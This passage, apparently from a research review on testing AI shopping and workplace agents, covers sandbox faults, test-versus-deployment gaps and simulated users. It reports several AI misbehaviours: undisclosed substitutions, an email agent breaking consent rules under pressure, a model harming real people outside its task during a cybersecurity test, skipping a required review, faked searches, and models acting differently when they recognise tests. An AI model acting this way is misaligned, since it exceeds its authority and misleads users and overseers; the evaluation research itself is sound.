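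Agents asked 2.3 times as many questions in these tasks as they did on average, and every agent did better on the details that only Jordan could supply. Agents seem more likely to ask a question when they meet a visible obstacle than when the instructions leave something out. But with only 13 tasks, a single different outcome changes an agent's success rate by nearly eight percentage points.

*iPrefBench* gives examples of agents handling the obstacle badly. One agent, sent to buy a ribeye steak like the one in Jordan's last Costco order, tried ten different searches and ran out of steps with an empty cart. Jordan would have accepted a New York strip from another store. In the grocery order with the missing chicken dish, the agent left the dish out and bought no substitute.

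The clearest silent substitution is the tumbler, which the agent bought in Rose Quartz instead of cream. Jordan had never mentioned Rose Quartz, and Jordan's hidden notes listed the same tumbler in black as an acceptable alternative. The agent could not see those notes, but it would have learned this by asking Jordan one question.

The sandbox shows that the agent made this change and did not disclose it. It gives much weaker evidence that the change was unwelcome, because the designers wrote Jordan's willingness to take black into a file. A real owner of a cream tumbler might prefer Rose Quartz to black, or might not care.

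### What happens when agents have to ask

If agents ask too few questions, a developer can make them ask more. The researchers added a clarification phase in which the agent reads the task and the history before it uses the phone, lists what it cannot settle, and asks Jordan about those points. They tried this with two models.

| | Sonnet 5, asking optional | Sonnet 5, clarification phase | Qwen 3.8-27B, asking optional | Qwen 3.8-27B, clarification phase |
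|---|---|---|---|---|
| Tasks fully correct | 39.2% | 53.8% | 26.2% | 35.4% |
| Recall | 25.7% | 85.0% | 21.2% | 69.0% |
| Precision | 60.4% | 42.5% | 70.6% | 60.9% |

With the clarification phase, both models completed more tasks correctly but also made more unnecessary requests. Dividing recall by precision gives the number of requests per needed detail. For every 100 needed details, Sonnet 5 originally made about 43 requests, 17 of them unnecessary. With the clarification phase it made 200, 115 of them unnecessary, so it obtained 59 more needed details and made 98 more unnecessary requests. Qwen obtained 48 more needed details with about 35 more unnecessary requests, a better ratio.

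A developer can use such figures to see the benefit of each level of questioning. They don't show which level to choose, because that depends on how much questioning people will tolerate, and the simulated Jordan answers every question without complaint. The researchers checked 89 of the simulator's answers and found that 86 fitted Jordan's profile and the question, but a simulator could pass this check without resembling a real customer.

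Timing also limits the clarification phase, which happens before the agent opens an app, while the television is still in stock. The agent could ask then what to do if the television sells out, and the answer would authorise a substitute in advance. But the agent can't foresee every change, and a long list of hypothetical questions would be tiresome for the user.

### Visa's shopping test

Success in the shopping test that Visa released in November 2026 depends almost entirely on asking shoppers what they need. *AI agents went shopping for TVs and laptops* (Roberts, 2026) reports that the shoppers were themselves agents. Each had a list of requirements, such as a television that works with a child's games console, but volunteered only part of it.

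A shopping agent passes a run only if it uncovers every requirement and then makes the right decision, which can be to buy nothing. Each model made 45 attempts. The average pass rate was 57.2%, but the best model passed 37 attempts (82.2%) and the worst passed 13 (28.9%).

That difference is far too large to be chance, but the order near the top is less certain. According to Roberts, agents built on Google and Meta models tied for first with 37 passes out of 45, and a Claude agent came third with 34, or 76%. Even if all 45 attempts were independent, a score of 37 would be compatible with a true pass rate from about 69% to 91%. The attempts were 15 scenarios repeated three times each, so the range is probably wider.

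Visa also reports that the five models that uncovered the most requirements passed 70.2% of their runs, against 44.4% for the five that uncovered the fewest. Part of this gap comes from the scoring, because a run cannot pass unless the agent uncovers every requirement. The gap therefore does not by itself show that better questions lead to better purchases.

Under the same rule, Visa fails a run if the agent buys a suitable television without learning about the games console. *iPrefBench* would accept the choice and record the missing question separately, under recall. Visa's stricter rule makes sense for judging whether an agent can be relied on next time, since an agent that chose correctly by luck may not do so again. However, it means that the 42.8% failure rate is not the share of shoppers who would have received something unsuitable.

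Visa has a commercial interest in the subject. It sells products for agent shopping, called Visa Intelligent Commerce, and presents them in its announcement as an answer to consumers' low trust in AI payments. A finding that agents are promising but unreliable suits Visa, so the design is worth checking. Visa has made this easier by publishing replays of the attempts.

The test ends before checkout, but the replays can show whether an agent understood the request well enough to judge a substitute. An agent that never learned about the games console cannot know that the $620 television lacks the right connection.

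### How much repetition proves

Because agents vary from run to run, a developer who wants to rule out a rare failure needs many clean runs.

Suppose an agent fails with probability p on each run, and the runs are independent. The chance of n runs without a failure is (1 − p)ⁿ. The 95% upper bound on the failure rate is the value of p at which that chance falls to 5%:

(1 − p)ⁿ = 0.05

Taking logarithms gives n × ln(1 − p) = ln 0.05, which is almost exactly −3. When p is small, ln(1 − p) is close to −p, so

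p ≈ 3/n

With 300 clean runs, the bound is about 1%. With 3,000, it is about 0.1%.

In *Intent Drift at SME Scale*, Voroshilov (2026) simulated a Hong Kong asset management firm whose agent had to email quarterly updates to clients. Recipients had to be existing clients, count as professional investors, and have agreed to receive marketing. During the task, a simulated manager complained repeatedly that the agent was reaching too few people.

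Voroshilov then added four controls, including a written statement of the task's purpose and a check before each email. In 15 runs with the controls, the agent contacted nobody outside the eligible group. The rule gives an upper bound of 3/15, or 20%, but the approximation is rough for so few runs, and the exact figure is 18%. The controls may work perfectly, but 15 clean runs can't show that they do, because an agent that contacted someone outside the group in one run out of six would still get through 15 runs cleanly about 6% of the time.

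Fifteen runs are enough to reveal a large difference, however. Voroshilov compared two versions of the agent's standing instructions without the added controls. When the instructions stated the three conditions, the agent emailed ineligible people in four of 15 runs. When they said only that the agent helped with client communications and quarterly reporting, it did so in 13 of 15, and in one run it reached 220 people when 14 were eligible. The 95% intervals for the two rates are about 8% to 55% and 60% to 98%, so they do not overlap. (The paper's summary gives two breaches instead of four, but that figure comes from a milder version with three complaints from the manager instead of six.)

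Instructions to a shopping agent should state its limits. The same model may behave very differently when told "Buy a television for under $600 and ask before changing the model" than when told "help with the shopping". A test that always spells out the limits won't show how the agent behaves when users leave them out.

The 3/n rule also depends on which scenarios the n runs cover. If a tester runs one scenario with a sold-out television 300 times without a failure, the 1% bound applies to that television in that shop, not to groceries or to a television whose return period changes at checkout. If the agent always acts the same way in a given situation, the 299 runs after the first add no information. To cover a range of purchases, the tester has to draw scenarios from that range.

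### When the sandbox itself is at fault

More runs can't correct a sandbox that gives the agent false information. Voroshilov found four faults during piloting, and in each case the sandbox returned a normal-looking reply and no error message. The right-hand column of the table gives a hypothetical equivalent of each fault in a television test.

| Fault in the sandbox | Effect in the email study | The same fault in a television test |
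|---|---|---|
| A search in a format the software didn't recognise returned an empty list | The agent learned, wrongly, that no client matched | The agent gives up although suitable sets are in stock |
| The software ignored misspelled field names | The agent believed it had filtered the records but received the whole database | A filter for "under $600" does nothing, and the agent takes a $900 set for one within budget |
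| Every portfolio lookup returned the same plausible figures | The agent could not detect its own mistakes | Every set shows the same specifications, so a poor substitute looks identical to a good one |
| A wider search returned only the 50 most compliant records | The agent could not reach ineligible people even if it tried | Searches never return a set above $600, so the agent cannot overspend |

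These faults distort the result in different directions. An empty list makes the agent look incapable, an ignored filter can make it look reckless, and the fault in the order of the records made it look safe. Voroshilov reports that this last fault completely prevented the sandbox from measuring ineligible contacts. A thousand clean runs in that sandbox would have given an upper bound of 0.3% on the rate of a failure that could not occur there.

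Voroshilov found this fault by deliberately looking for ways the sandbox might be protecting the agent, not through a failing test. The faults invalidated six pilot runs and led Voroshilov to discard another 45. The final sandbox returns explicit errors, and a script of 15 checks must pass before any run.

The analysis had two more errors. A summary table left out one type of breach, so a failure present in 17 of 20 runs appeared as zeros. The software also counted blocked emails as sent, which reversed the result of an experiment testing which controls worked. Both errors could easily occur in a shopping test. For example, if a payment limit stops the $620 order, the software could still count it as a purchase.

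Nobody knows how common such faults are in other sandboxes, because few developers have an incentive to publish them. Voroshilov, who works commercially in AI governance advice, deserves some credit for publishing these. A simple check before testing an agent is to run a script that deliberately buys the wrong television, exceeds the limit and misspells a search, then confirm that the sandbox permits or rejects each action as the real shop would and that the grader records it.

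### What a sandbox needs to support a claim

Singh and colleagues offer a way to locate such faults. They describe a sandbox as a combination of eight components:

S = (U, E, B, C, M, I, A, R)

In a television-shopping test, U is the agent under test, E is the imitation shop, and B is the boundary that keeps orders and payments from reaching the outside world. C covers what the tester can vary, such as prices and stock. M is the monitoring, I is the means of stopping a run, and A is the saved evidence. R is the risk that remains after the test, including everything the shop fails to represent. The empty lists and ignored filters were faults in the shop (E), and the miscounted emails were a fault in how the study read the saved evidence (A).

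Singh and colleagues distinguish five overlapping types of sandbox: simulations, digital twins, security sandboxes, agent-based sandboxes and regulatory sandboxes. A simulation lets a tester vary conditions cheaply, but it needs calibration before its results are a useful guide to the real world. A digital twin takes data from a real system, which helps testers replay what happened there but can also give attackers a way in. Security sandboxes contain staged attacks. A regulatory sandbox, unlike the others, is a legal arrangement for a supervised trial. Its approvals and reports document that a regulator oversaw the trial, but do not prove that the product works.

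For any type, Singh and colleagues propose a weakest-link rule, under which a claim about deployment can be no stronger than the weakest piece of evidence it needs. To support the claim that an agent rarely exceeds its budget in live shops, for example, a test needs a realistic shop, a good range of stock-outs and complete records, among other things. If the test shop's search function hides every expensive television, excellent records cannot make up for that flaw.

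An average would let a thousand well-recorded runs outweigh a fault that makes all of them meaningless. The rule counts only the evidence that a particular claim needs. For example, someone who claims only that one agent exceeds its budget more often than another in a given test shop doesn't have to show that the shop resembles a real one.

### Trying an action on a copy of the current state

Developers can also use a sandbox while an agent is working, to try an action before it takes effect. Zhao, Liu and colleagues (2026) tested this method in *Predictive Safety Guardrails Do Not Always Make LLM Agents Safer*. When the agent proposes an action, software copies the current state of the system, carries out the action on the copy, and checks the outcome against the safety rules. If the outcome passes, the agent may act on the original system. If it fails, the software blocks the action and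 asks the agent for another proposal, which it tests in the same way.

Suppose the television agent is about to order the $620 model. The order goes through in the copy for a total of $620, which fails a check against the user's $600 limit, so the real order is never placed. The trial would also catch a $580 set whose price with tax exceeds $600, if the copy calculates tax as the shop does.

Zhao and colleagues tried the method on a benchmark of digital office tasks, so the "original system" was itself a test environment. Without any advance check, an agent based on Qwen3.5-27B scored 76.8 out of 100 for safety, meaning how well it kept to the rules on tools, data and information sharing. With trials on a copy, its safety score rose to 84.7, but its task completion score fell from 83.6 to 78.3. The agent did about as well when a language model's forecast of the outcome replaced the trial,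 scoring 85.1 for safety and 82.4 for completion.

Surprisingly, carrying out the action gave no better result than predicting it. One reason is that a trial covers a single action. A trial can show that adding a television to the cart is harmless, but the agent may still make an unauthorised change three steps later. Zhao and colleagues found that violations continued later in the runs even when the feedback on individual actions was correct.

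To test whether the content of the feedback mattered, they also reversed the forecasts, so that the check blocked safe actions and passed risky ones. The safety score rose to 90.1 and the completion score dropped to 13.7. An agent that gets hardly anything done has few chances to break a rule, just as a shopping agent that never buys anything would have a perfect record on substitutions. A safety score therefore means little without the completion score.

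A copy also leaves out anything outside the system that the developer can copy. In a group-reservation task from the same benchmark, the agent had asked the provider a question. It recognised that waiting for the answer would be safer, but authorised and submitted the booking anyway. The system reported success before the provider had answered. That agent had no advance check, but a trial on a copy could have reported the same success, because the provider's answer did not yet exist to be copied.

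In live shopping, a real order may fail after a successful trial because another customer has bought the last set or the bank declines the payment. The agent's developer can usually copy the user's cart and spending limit, but seldom the retailer's stock system. The check can also apply only the rules it has been given. It can compare $620 with a limit of $600, but if the user set no limit, it can't determine whether they would rather pay more or wait a week. The trial can still produce an accurate preview of the order, which the agent could show the user before asking how to proceed.

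### Which changes, how often, and whether the agent discloses them

Which condition an agent ignores can depend on what it would gain by ignoring another. Voroshilov varied the client records to see which condition the agent would drop under pressure. In one version, 14 people were eligible. Ignoring investor status would have raised that to 94, and ignoring consent to 140. The agent ignored investor status and respected consent. In another version, eight people were eligible. Ignoring investor status would have raised that only to 19, while ignoring consent would again have raised it to 140. This time the agent ignored consent in all 15 runs.

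Voroshilov concludes that the agent drops whichever condition gains it the most contacts. The numbers fit that only loosely, since ignoring consent would have gained more people in both versions. Perhaps the agent respected consent as long as it could reach a reasonable total some other way. On either reading, the same model with the same instructions broke a different rule because the records differed. An agent shopping for a television might similarly switch brands while other sets under $600 are in stock, and break the price limit once they have sold out. A tester who tries only one stock level would see only one of these changes.

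How often an agent "makes a change" depends on which step the tester counts. In all 15 runs of the version with stated conditions and six complaints from the manager, the agent ran at least one search that ignored a condition, but it emailed ineligible people in only four. Such a search may itself be a problem when it involves personal data, but looking at $620 televisions in a shop does no harm and may help the agent offer the user a choice. For substitutions, the count that matters is the number of orders that differ from the instruction.

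Checking whether an agent disclosed what it did requires comparing the order with what the agent told the user. The message about the tumbler was accurate but left out the colour, which appeared only in the order. Similarly, each email in Voroshilov's study was well written and correctly calculated, and a compliance officer reading them one at a time would have found nothing wrong, because the problem was who received them.

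A harness stores both, so a tester can count all of this. For example, in 100 runs where the television sells out, an agent might ask the user in 50, give up in 20 and buy a more expensive model without asking in 30. Its closing message might omit the higher price in eight of those 30 purchases. The tester can identify all eight of these silent substitutions without knowing what any customer would have thought of the television.

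## Comparisons of agents' behaviour in tests and in deployment

If an agent makes eight silent substitutions in 100 test orders, a developer might expect about eight in 100 similar live orders. That is reasonable only if the agent behaves the same way whether or not the order is real, an assumption behind every agent test.

### The equal-behaviour assumption

Santos-Grueiro (2026), in *When Evaluation Becomes a Side Channel*, calls this assumption "stationarity". A run takes place in one of two "regimes", evaluation (r_E) or deployment (r_D). The agent's policy, π(a | x, r), is the probability that it takes action a on task x in regime r. The assumption is that for every task

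π(a | x, r_E) ≈ π(a | x, r_D)

A tester observes only how an agent behaves in tests. An agent that always asks before buying a more expensive television can produce the same test records as one that asks only when it suspects a test.

Nobody tells the agent whether it is in a test or in deployment, but it may pick up cues, such as a customer with no past orders or a product page full of placeholder text. If it acts on those cues, the assumption that it behaves the same in both settings fails. Santos-Grueiro derives an upper limit on the gap between test and deployment behaviour, which depends on how much information about the setting reaches the internal representations behind the agent's decisions. The actual gap can be much smaller, because an agent may recognise a test and still act as it would in deployment.

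Santos-Grueiro argues that harder and more varied tests cover more situations but do not remove the cues that distinguish tests from deployment. If 10,000 imitation shops all use the same placeholder text, the results show only how the agent behaves when it sees that text.

Test and live results can also differ because the test leaves out conditions found in deployment. Suppose an agent asks before substituting in 90% of test orders but in only 60% of live ones. When the developer copies the live orders into the sandbox, the agent asks in 70% of them. The orders account for 20 points of the 30-point difference. Live customers may have long purchase histories, for example, which made one agent in *iPrefBench* ask less. The other 10 points come from some difference between the sandbox and the live shop. The agent may have recognised the test, or the copy may be inaccurate in some other way.

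### How often models recognise a test

OpenAI researchers measured recognition in the company's GPT-5.2 model in three ways. *Predicting LLM Safety Before Release by Simulating Deployment* (Williams, Sheahan and colleagues, 2026) compared conventional tests with real ChatGPT conversations.

| Measure | Conventional tests | Real conversations |
|---|---|---|
| A separate copy of the model, when asked, labels the record a test | 98.9% to 100% | 5.38% |
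| The model's written reasoning mentions an alignment test (a test of whether it behaves as intended) | 1.2% to 26.8% (alignment tests only) | 0.018% |
| The model's written reasoning discusses how it will be graded or monitored | 0.84% to 76% | 0.12% |

The top row measures the ability to recognise a test. The separate copy could do this from obvious signs, such as an exam-style question or a request for a file called "solution.py", but the model doing the task may never have considered whether it was being tested. The lower rows count only recognition that the model wrote down, so they miss any that it left unstated. The true rate of recognition probably lies between the two kinds of measure, which are very far apart for alignment tests.

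Newer models' reasoning often mentions that they are being evaluated. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026), the safety report released with the model in September, includes results from Apollo Research, an outside group that tested Astra for deception and sabotage. In these tests, Astra's reasoning mentioned being evaluated in 41.1% of runs at a high reasoning setting and 50.6% at the highest, compared with 27.7% for the older GPT-5.5 at the first of these settings. Given these rates and its short testing period, Apollo concluded that Astra's low rate of misbehaviour was not substantial evidence for or against the model's alignment.

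Simple classifiers trained on a model's internal activity can separate test-like from deployment-like contexts, according to *Disentangling Verbalized Evaluation Awareness and Refusal through Neuron-Level Intervention* (2026). This shows that the activity contains this information, but not that the model uses it. *A Model Organism for Studying Unverbalized Evaluation Awareness* (2026) says that stated rates of test recognition may be unreliable, and that earlier methods could not both identify the individual runs in which a model recognised a test and keep the model from mentioning it.

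None of these figures comes from a shopping test. Agents may find an imitation shop with working pages harder to recognise as a test than an exam question, but that is an assumption until someone measures it.

### Whether recognition changes behaviour

*Evaluation Awareness in Language Models* (2026) reviews earlier work and finds mixed evidence on whether models behave differently when they recognise a test. Knecht, Florin and Hagendorff inserted remarks about being tested into the reasoning of open-weight models and found little effect on their benchmark answers. Aranguri and Bloom found that models which mentioned being tested tended to behave more safely, and that these mentions made one model, Kimi K2.5, refuse more requests on a safety benchmark. Another group trained models on documents describing how tests are designed. Those models scored as safer without mentioning a test, so filtering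 out runs that mention one would not have corrected their scores.

In an OpenAI simulation of 54,218 coding tasks, Astra received 34 flags for serious misbehaviour, 53% fewer than the 73 its predecessor, GPT-5.6 Sol, received. The reduction was about 57% when OpenAI kept only the tasks where neither model's reasoning showed signs of recognising a test. Test recognition visible in the models' reasoning therefore does not explain the improvement, though recognition they did not express still could.

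A model can believe that its surroundings are simulated without realising that anyone is checking its conduct. It may then be careless because it thinks nothing is at stake, and so misbehave more in the test than it would in deployment. If it suspects that its conduct is being checked, it may behave unusually well, and the test will show less misbehaviour than deployment would. For example, a shopping agent might buy a $620 television without asking because it believes the shop is imaginary, or ask about every detail because it guesses that someone is counting its questions.

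### When a test reached real people

In July 2026, the UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that evaluates advanced models, gave Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5 internet access during a cybersecurity test. UK AISI's *Investigating alignment failures in AISI's incident* (2026) reports that the model took harmful, unauthorised actions against people who had nothing to do with the test. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026) reports unauthorised actions affecting real people or organisations in nine of 43 runs. In the most serious case, the model had described the people it was targeting as part of the exercise.

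In *Alignment Investigation of Mythos 5's behaviour*, Järviniemi, Souly and colleagues (2026) replayed that case without internet access to find out whether better information would have stopped the model. Long runs produce more text than a model can process at once, so the harness replaces earlier steps with a summary. The researchers added up to 16 clarifications to this summary, each suggesting or stating that the target was a real person unconnected with the test, or that the model was working on the real internet. They ran the model 25 times at each of nine levels, from no clarifications to all 16.

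The clarifications did not lower the rate of harmful conduct. Even with all 16, the model continued in every run. Yet when the researchers stopped and asked it directly, about four clarifications were enough for it to answer, more often than not, that continuing would harm a real person and was outside its task. When the summary also included an explicit prohibition, the model continued in only three of 25 runs.

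Testers therefore can't rely on telling an agent that a customer is real to make it behave as it would with a real customer. They also can't replace a test with an interview, because an agent might say that it should never exceed a budget without asking, then do so several steps into a difficult order. However, Järviniemi and colleagues studied only cybersecurity tasks, and their replay was itself a simulation, which the model could have recognised.

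Järviniemi and colleagues also ran eight models through 100 simulated scenarios of the same general type. Mythos 5 reached the last stage of the harmful conduct in 60% of runs, compared with 0.3% for Mythos 5.1 and 0% for Opus 5.5, two later Anthropic models. But Mythos 5 raised the possibility of an alignment test in only 2% of runs, and the newer Anthropic models did so far more often. The newer models may behave better or may be better at noticing tests, and the researchers could not tell how much each contributed to the lower rates.

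Models also mistake real work for a test. In OpenAI's live coding traffic, 0.76% of trajectories contained reasoning about being evaluated. A shopping agent that made the same mistake could treat a customer's real order as part of a test. Järviniemi and colleagues advise testers to count bad behaviour in a simulation as important evidence even when the model has said the setting is simulated, because models also say this about real settings.

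### Re-creating 50 real coding sessions

Testers can try to remove the cues that show a model it is being tested. *Improving Evaluation Realism with Inference-Time Compute and Deployment Scaffolds* (Ahlqvist, Guan and colleagues, 2026) tests two ways of doing this with Petri, an open-source testing tool. In Petri, one model (the auditor) plays the user and makes up every tool reply, while the model under test does the task.

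They collected 50 real sessions in which people doing AI safety research had used Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent. For each session, they gave the auditor the user's first message and had it re-create the rest. Since the task was the same in both versions, any difference in realism had to come from the simulated surroundings or from the way the run unfolded.

Another copy of the model under test then compared each re-creation with its original and chose the more realistic one. It judged every pair in both orders, which gave 100 judgements per model. The "realism win rate" is the share of judgements in which it chose the re-creation. If the copy could not tell re-creations from originals, the rate would be about 50%.

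In one method, critique refinement, the auditor drafts a message or tool reply, a copy of the tested model explains what looks artificial about it, and the auditor revises the draft. The copy then picks the more lifelike version. In this experiment, the auditor went through four rounds of this at each turn. The other method, DISH, runs the tested model inside the agent software that people use, so that it sees the same standing instructions and tool descriptions as in deployment.

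Critique refinement raised the win rate by 11 to 26 percentage points across the four models tested. DISH raised it by 6 to 16 points on three of them and did not help on the fourth, Opus 4.7. Using both methods did not consistently beat using the better one alone. This was surprising because the combination had worked best for every model in a separate set of high-stakes coding scenarios.

Ahlqvist and colleagues do not know why the gains failed to add up. Both methods may remove some of the same cues, which would leave the second with less to fix. The measure is also imprecise. With 100 judgements, an observed win rate of 20% is compatible with a true rate of roughly 13% to 29%, so a small extra gain could easily go unnoticed. The judging model's preferences were also sometimes circular (A over B, B over C and C over A), so points on a scale based on them need not add up even if the improvements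 do.

Even with the better method, the win rate for Sonnet 4.6 and Opus 4.8 stayed below 20%, meaning that a copy of the model picked out the real session more than four times in five. The tasks were ordinary, which suggests that models can recognise a test from its simulated surroundings even when the plot isn't contrived.

Greater realism also changed which failures appeared in the tests. In a broader set of 149 scenarios, critique refinement made the tests longer and less blunt. Scores for worrying behaviour rose for three models and fell for GPT-5.5. In the more realistic version of one scenario, the agent was told that a manager reviewed any reports to senior executives. When an executive asked for data, Opus 4.8 emailed it directly and skipped the review. The original version could not have revealed this failure because it included no review. A shopping sandbox that never requires approval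 would miss the same kind of failure, whether or not the agent knew it was in a test.

The more lifelike tests followed the tester's plan less closely, especially with GPT-5.5. For example, if the plan calls for a television to sell out, the test may produce a very believable shopping trip in which the television stays in stock.

### Tests built from production conversations

A developer that already has an agent in use can test the next one on its records. Williams and colleagues took conversations from one OpenAI model's deployment, cut each one off after a randomly chosen user message, and had the next model write the reply. They used a grader to count misbehaviour in the new replies and forecast its rate after release. Once the new model was in use, they checked the forecast by applying the same grader to its real conversations. They analysed about 1.3 million conversations from four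 releases.

Among types of misbehaviour whose rate changed by at least half, the forecasts correctly predicted a rise or fall 84% of the time. OpenAI's usual test of deliberately difficult prompts covers only some of these types. On those, it predicted the direction correctly 54% of the time, compared with 92% for the new method. The predicted rates were generally within a factor of two to five of the real ones.

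Some forecasts were badly wrong, however. For GPT-5.4, the method predicted 1.7 cases per 100,000 of "calculator hacking", in which the model uses its browser as a calculator while acting as though it had run a search. The real rate was 35.2, about 21 times higher. Across all 20 types of misbehaviour, the forecasts were no better on average than assuming that rates would not change from the previous model.

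Williams and colleagues separated errors caused by the imitation environment from errors caused by changes in what users sent the model. They first had GPT-5.4 answer messages from its own deployment again and compared the result with its real rate. Any difference had to come from the environment, because the model and the mix of conversations were the same. To isolate the effect of changes in users' messages, they then compared these replies with GPT-5.4's replies to messages from the previous model's deployment. The environment caused most of the largest errors. Without its effect, the largest error would have been a factor of about 2.5.

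The environment is harder to copy for agents, because each step can depend on files, services and stock that have since changed. Williams and colleagues therefore had a language model simulate the tool replies in about 120,000 internal OpenAI coding sessions. Without other resources to draw on, a judging model mistook the simulated version for the real one 11.6% of the time. The rate rose to 49.5%, close to the 50% expected from guessing, when the simulator had access to the original session, a copy of the code from that date, a database of past tool replies, and read-only live services.

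That is far better than the rates below 20% in the study of 50 sessions, but the tasks and the judges were different. Williams and colleagues regenerated only the final turn of a session with a real history, whereas Ahlqvist and colleagues had to invent everything after the first message. Read-only access to a shop could supply today's prices and stock, but the simulator would still have to make up the shop's reply to an order.

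Models may recognise even a replay as a test. When OpenAI tested Astra this way, its reasoning showed awareness of evaluation in 9.6% of trajectories, compared with 2.8% for GPT-5.6 Sol and 0.76% in the original traffic. Several models had produced that traffic, so some of the difference may reflect Astra's own tendencies. A judging model chose Astra's simulated version over the real one 42.6% of the time. OpenAI considers this figure more informative.

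### Which remedy addresses which cause

Some remedies change the agent instead of the test. Santos-Grueiro trained two open-weight models to suppress internal features that reveal whether they are being tested or deployed. The models had three deliberately built-in failures, including writing insecure code only when a trigger was present. The training reduced the failures without a measurable loss of usefulness. However, a classifier could sometimes still distinguish tests from deployment using the model's internal activity, and stronger training sometimes made a failure disappear and then return. Santos-Grueiro concludes that the method makes it harder for a model to behave differently in tests but can't guarantee that it won't.

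Such training does not help when a test lacks conditions that are present in deployment, and their absence can greatly change the results. OpenAI gives its agents a confirmation policy that tells them when to get the user's approval, for example before some purchases. In deliberately difficult workplace tests, GPT-5.6 Sol made unauthorised transactions 38.0% of the time without the policy and 7.4% with it. Users get the policy by default, so leaving it out of these tests would overstate the rate about fivefold, and including it would correct the error.

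| Remedy | If the agent recognises the test | If the test omits live conditions |
|---|---|---|
| More lifelike messages and tool replies | Removes some cues | Helps only if it brings in the missing condition |
| The agent software used in deployment | Removes some cues | Supplies the live instructions and tools |
| Starting from production conversations | Removes most cues in the request | Supplies real requests, but only from past use |
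| Training the agent to ignore the regime | Weakens the agent's response to cues | No effect |
| Adding stock-outs, approval rules or long purchase histories | No direct effect, and a contrived event can add a cue | Supplies the condition |

Production conversations cover both causes best, but they reflect what users asked of an earlier agent. If the old agent could only recommend televisions and the new one can pay for them, the records contain no payments to replay. Williams and colleagues add that even a million replayed conversations can miss a very rare failure.

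### The missing user decision

Even if the remedies made the agent behave identically in the sandbox and the shop, the acceptance probability would still be unknown, because no paying customers make decisions in the sandbox.

A recorded order can't show how the customer would have responded to an offer the old agent never made. Suppose the old agent found the $580 set sold out and offered a $590 one, and the customer agreed. The developer replays the order up to the stock-out, and the new agent offers the $620 set instead. The customer's recorded "yes" was to the $590 set, so the developer has to end the replay there or have a model invent the reply. Williams and colleagues stop after one response and acknowledge that their method may miss how users and models adapt to each other over several turns. The 50 coding comparisons also end before the user's second message.

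If the new agent makes the same $590 offer, the old "yes" is a real customer's decision about that offer, but the developer could have read it in the live order without running the test.

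## Comparisons of simulated users with people

A developer can check a user simulator by giving people the same tasks and the same agent. Two research groups did this with τ-bench, a popular test of customer-service agents. Zhou, Sun and colleagues (2026), in *Mind the Sim2Real Gap in User Simulation for Agentic Tasks*, compared 31 simulators with 451 people. Seshadri, Cahyawijaya and colleagues (2026), in *Lost in Simulation*, recruited people in the United States, India, Kenya and Nigeria.

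### How τ-bench works

*τ-bench* (Yao, Shinn and colleagues, 2024) describes 115 tasks for an online shop and 50 for an airline. The agent receives a written policy and a set of tools. The shop's policy, for example, lets a customer exchange items from a delivered order only once, and only for another version of the same product. The shop's tools read and change a database of 500 customers, 50 products and 1,000 orders. Neither the agent nor the customer can see the database directly.

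In the original test, GPT-4 played the customer and followed an instruction that the agent could not see. In one task, the customer is Mei Davis, who wants to return a water bottle and exchange a pet bed and an office chair for the cheapest versions. If the agent can do only the return or only the exchange, she prefers whichever saves more money, and she wants to know how much each would save.

The grader computes

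r = r_action × r_output

where each factor is 0 or 1. The first is 1 if the final database is identical to the expected one, and the second is 1 if the agent's messages contain the required information. To pass Mei's task, the agent must return the bottle, change nothing else, and mention both $54.04 and $41.64. Yao and colleagues acknowledge that an agent still gets r = 1 if it breaks the policy by returning the bottle without asking Mei to confirm.

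The 2024 paper also introduced pass^k, the chance that an agent passes the same task in all k runs. If an agent passes c of n runs, the estimate for that task is C(c, k) / C(n, k), the share of all possible groups of k runs in which every run passed. With six passes in eight runs, pass^2 is 15/28, or about 54%. GPT-4o, the best agent in the paper, passed 61.2% of its runs in the shop, but its pass^8 was below 25%.

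Comparing databases works only if each task has a single correct outcome. If an instruction left out the preferred payment method, the simulated customer might choose differently from run to run, and an agent that acted correctly could fail. Yao and colleagues therefore ran the shop tasks repeatedly and rewrote the instructions until they found no ambiguity.

The instruction therefore also has to specify which substitutes the customer would accept. In one task, the customer wants to swap a 500 ml water bottle for a particular 1,000 ml one, and the instruction allows a different material if that exact bottle is no longer available. A real customer might not know whether steel is acceptable until the agent offers it, but in τ-bench that indecision would be a fault in the task.

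Even with such instructions, the simulator can agree too easily. In one run, the simulated customer didn't check a lamp's features before accepting the agent's recommendation. Yao and colleagues reply that real customers also vary in skill and knowledge, and that agents should cope with all of them. That is fair, but a developer still needs to know how often real customers fail to check.

### What changed when people played the customer

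Zhou, Sun and colleagues kept the tasks, the grader and the agent (GPT-5.2) the same and changed only the customer. Three people attempted each of the 165 tasks, for 495 conversations in all. They read the customer's instruction, chatted with the agent, ended the conversation when they thought the task was over, and filled in a survey.

The agent passed 63.6% of its conversations with people. It did better with most of the general-purpose simulators, passing 77.8% with the most favourable one. It scored below 63.6% with four models trained to imitate users or human conversation, but the researchers attribute this to the models' difficulty in following complicated instructions, not to greater realism.

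The simulators made the agent's work easier by volunteering information and staying polite. For example, GPT-4o wrote very differently from people:

| Share of the customer's messages | People | GPT-4o |
|---|---|---|
| Three words or fewer | 29.0% | 1.0% |
| Contain a polite expression | 15.3% | 49.0% |
| Express uncertainty | 7.3% | 14.6% |
| Propose a different approach | 8.4% | 19.1% |

In a task about returning an air purifier, one participant gave only "Daiki Johnson 80273" for the name and postcode and later could not identify the order. The conversation took eight customer turns. GPT-4o answered the same questions in full sentences and finished in three turns.

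Simulators also rarely pushed back. In an airline task, a participant whose agent had the wrong booking answered "No" and then "Wrong reservation", twice. When the agent told GPT-4o that a booking was not the trip it had described, GPT-4o apologised, asked for help finding the right one, and told the agent to add three bags to the booking in question.

The evidence on pushback is weaker than the evidence on politeness. Zhou, Sun and colleagues counted words such as "unacceptable" across all the customer's messages, without checking whether the agent had just made a mistake. Their examples are real, but the researchers chose them to illustrate the pattern.

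*Do Simulated Users Push Back Like Real Users?* (2026) cites earlier findings that simulated participants answer questions more accurately than people and that role-played characters reveal knowledge they should not have.

### The User-Sim Index

Zhou, Sun and colleagues combine six comparisons into a score from 0 to 100:

USI = (D1 + D2 + D3 + D4 + (1 − ECE) × 100 + Eval) / 6

D1 to D4 measure how closely the simulator's behaviour matches people's in communication style, information sharing, clarification and reaction to errors. ECE, the calibration error, measures how much the agent's success rates with the simulator differ from its rates with people. Eval measures how closely the simulator's survey ratings match people's.

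Each of the four behavioural scores averages several comparisons of the form

2 × min(M, H) / (M + H) × 100

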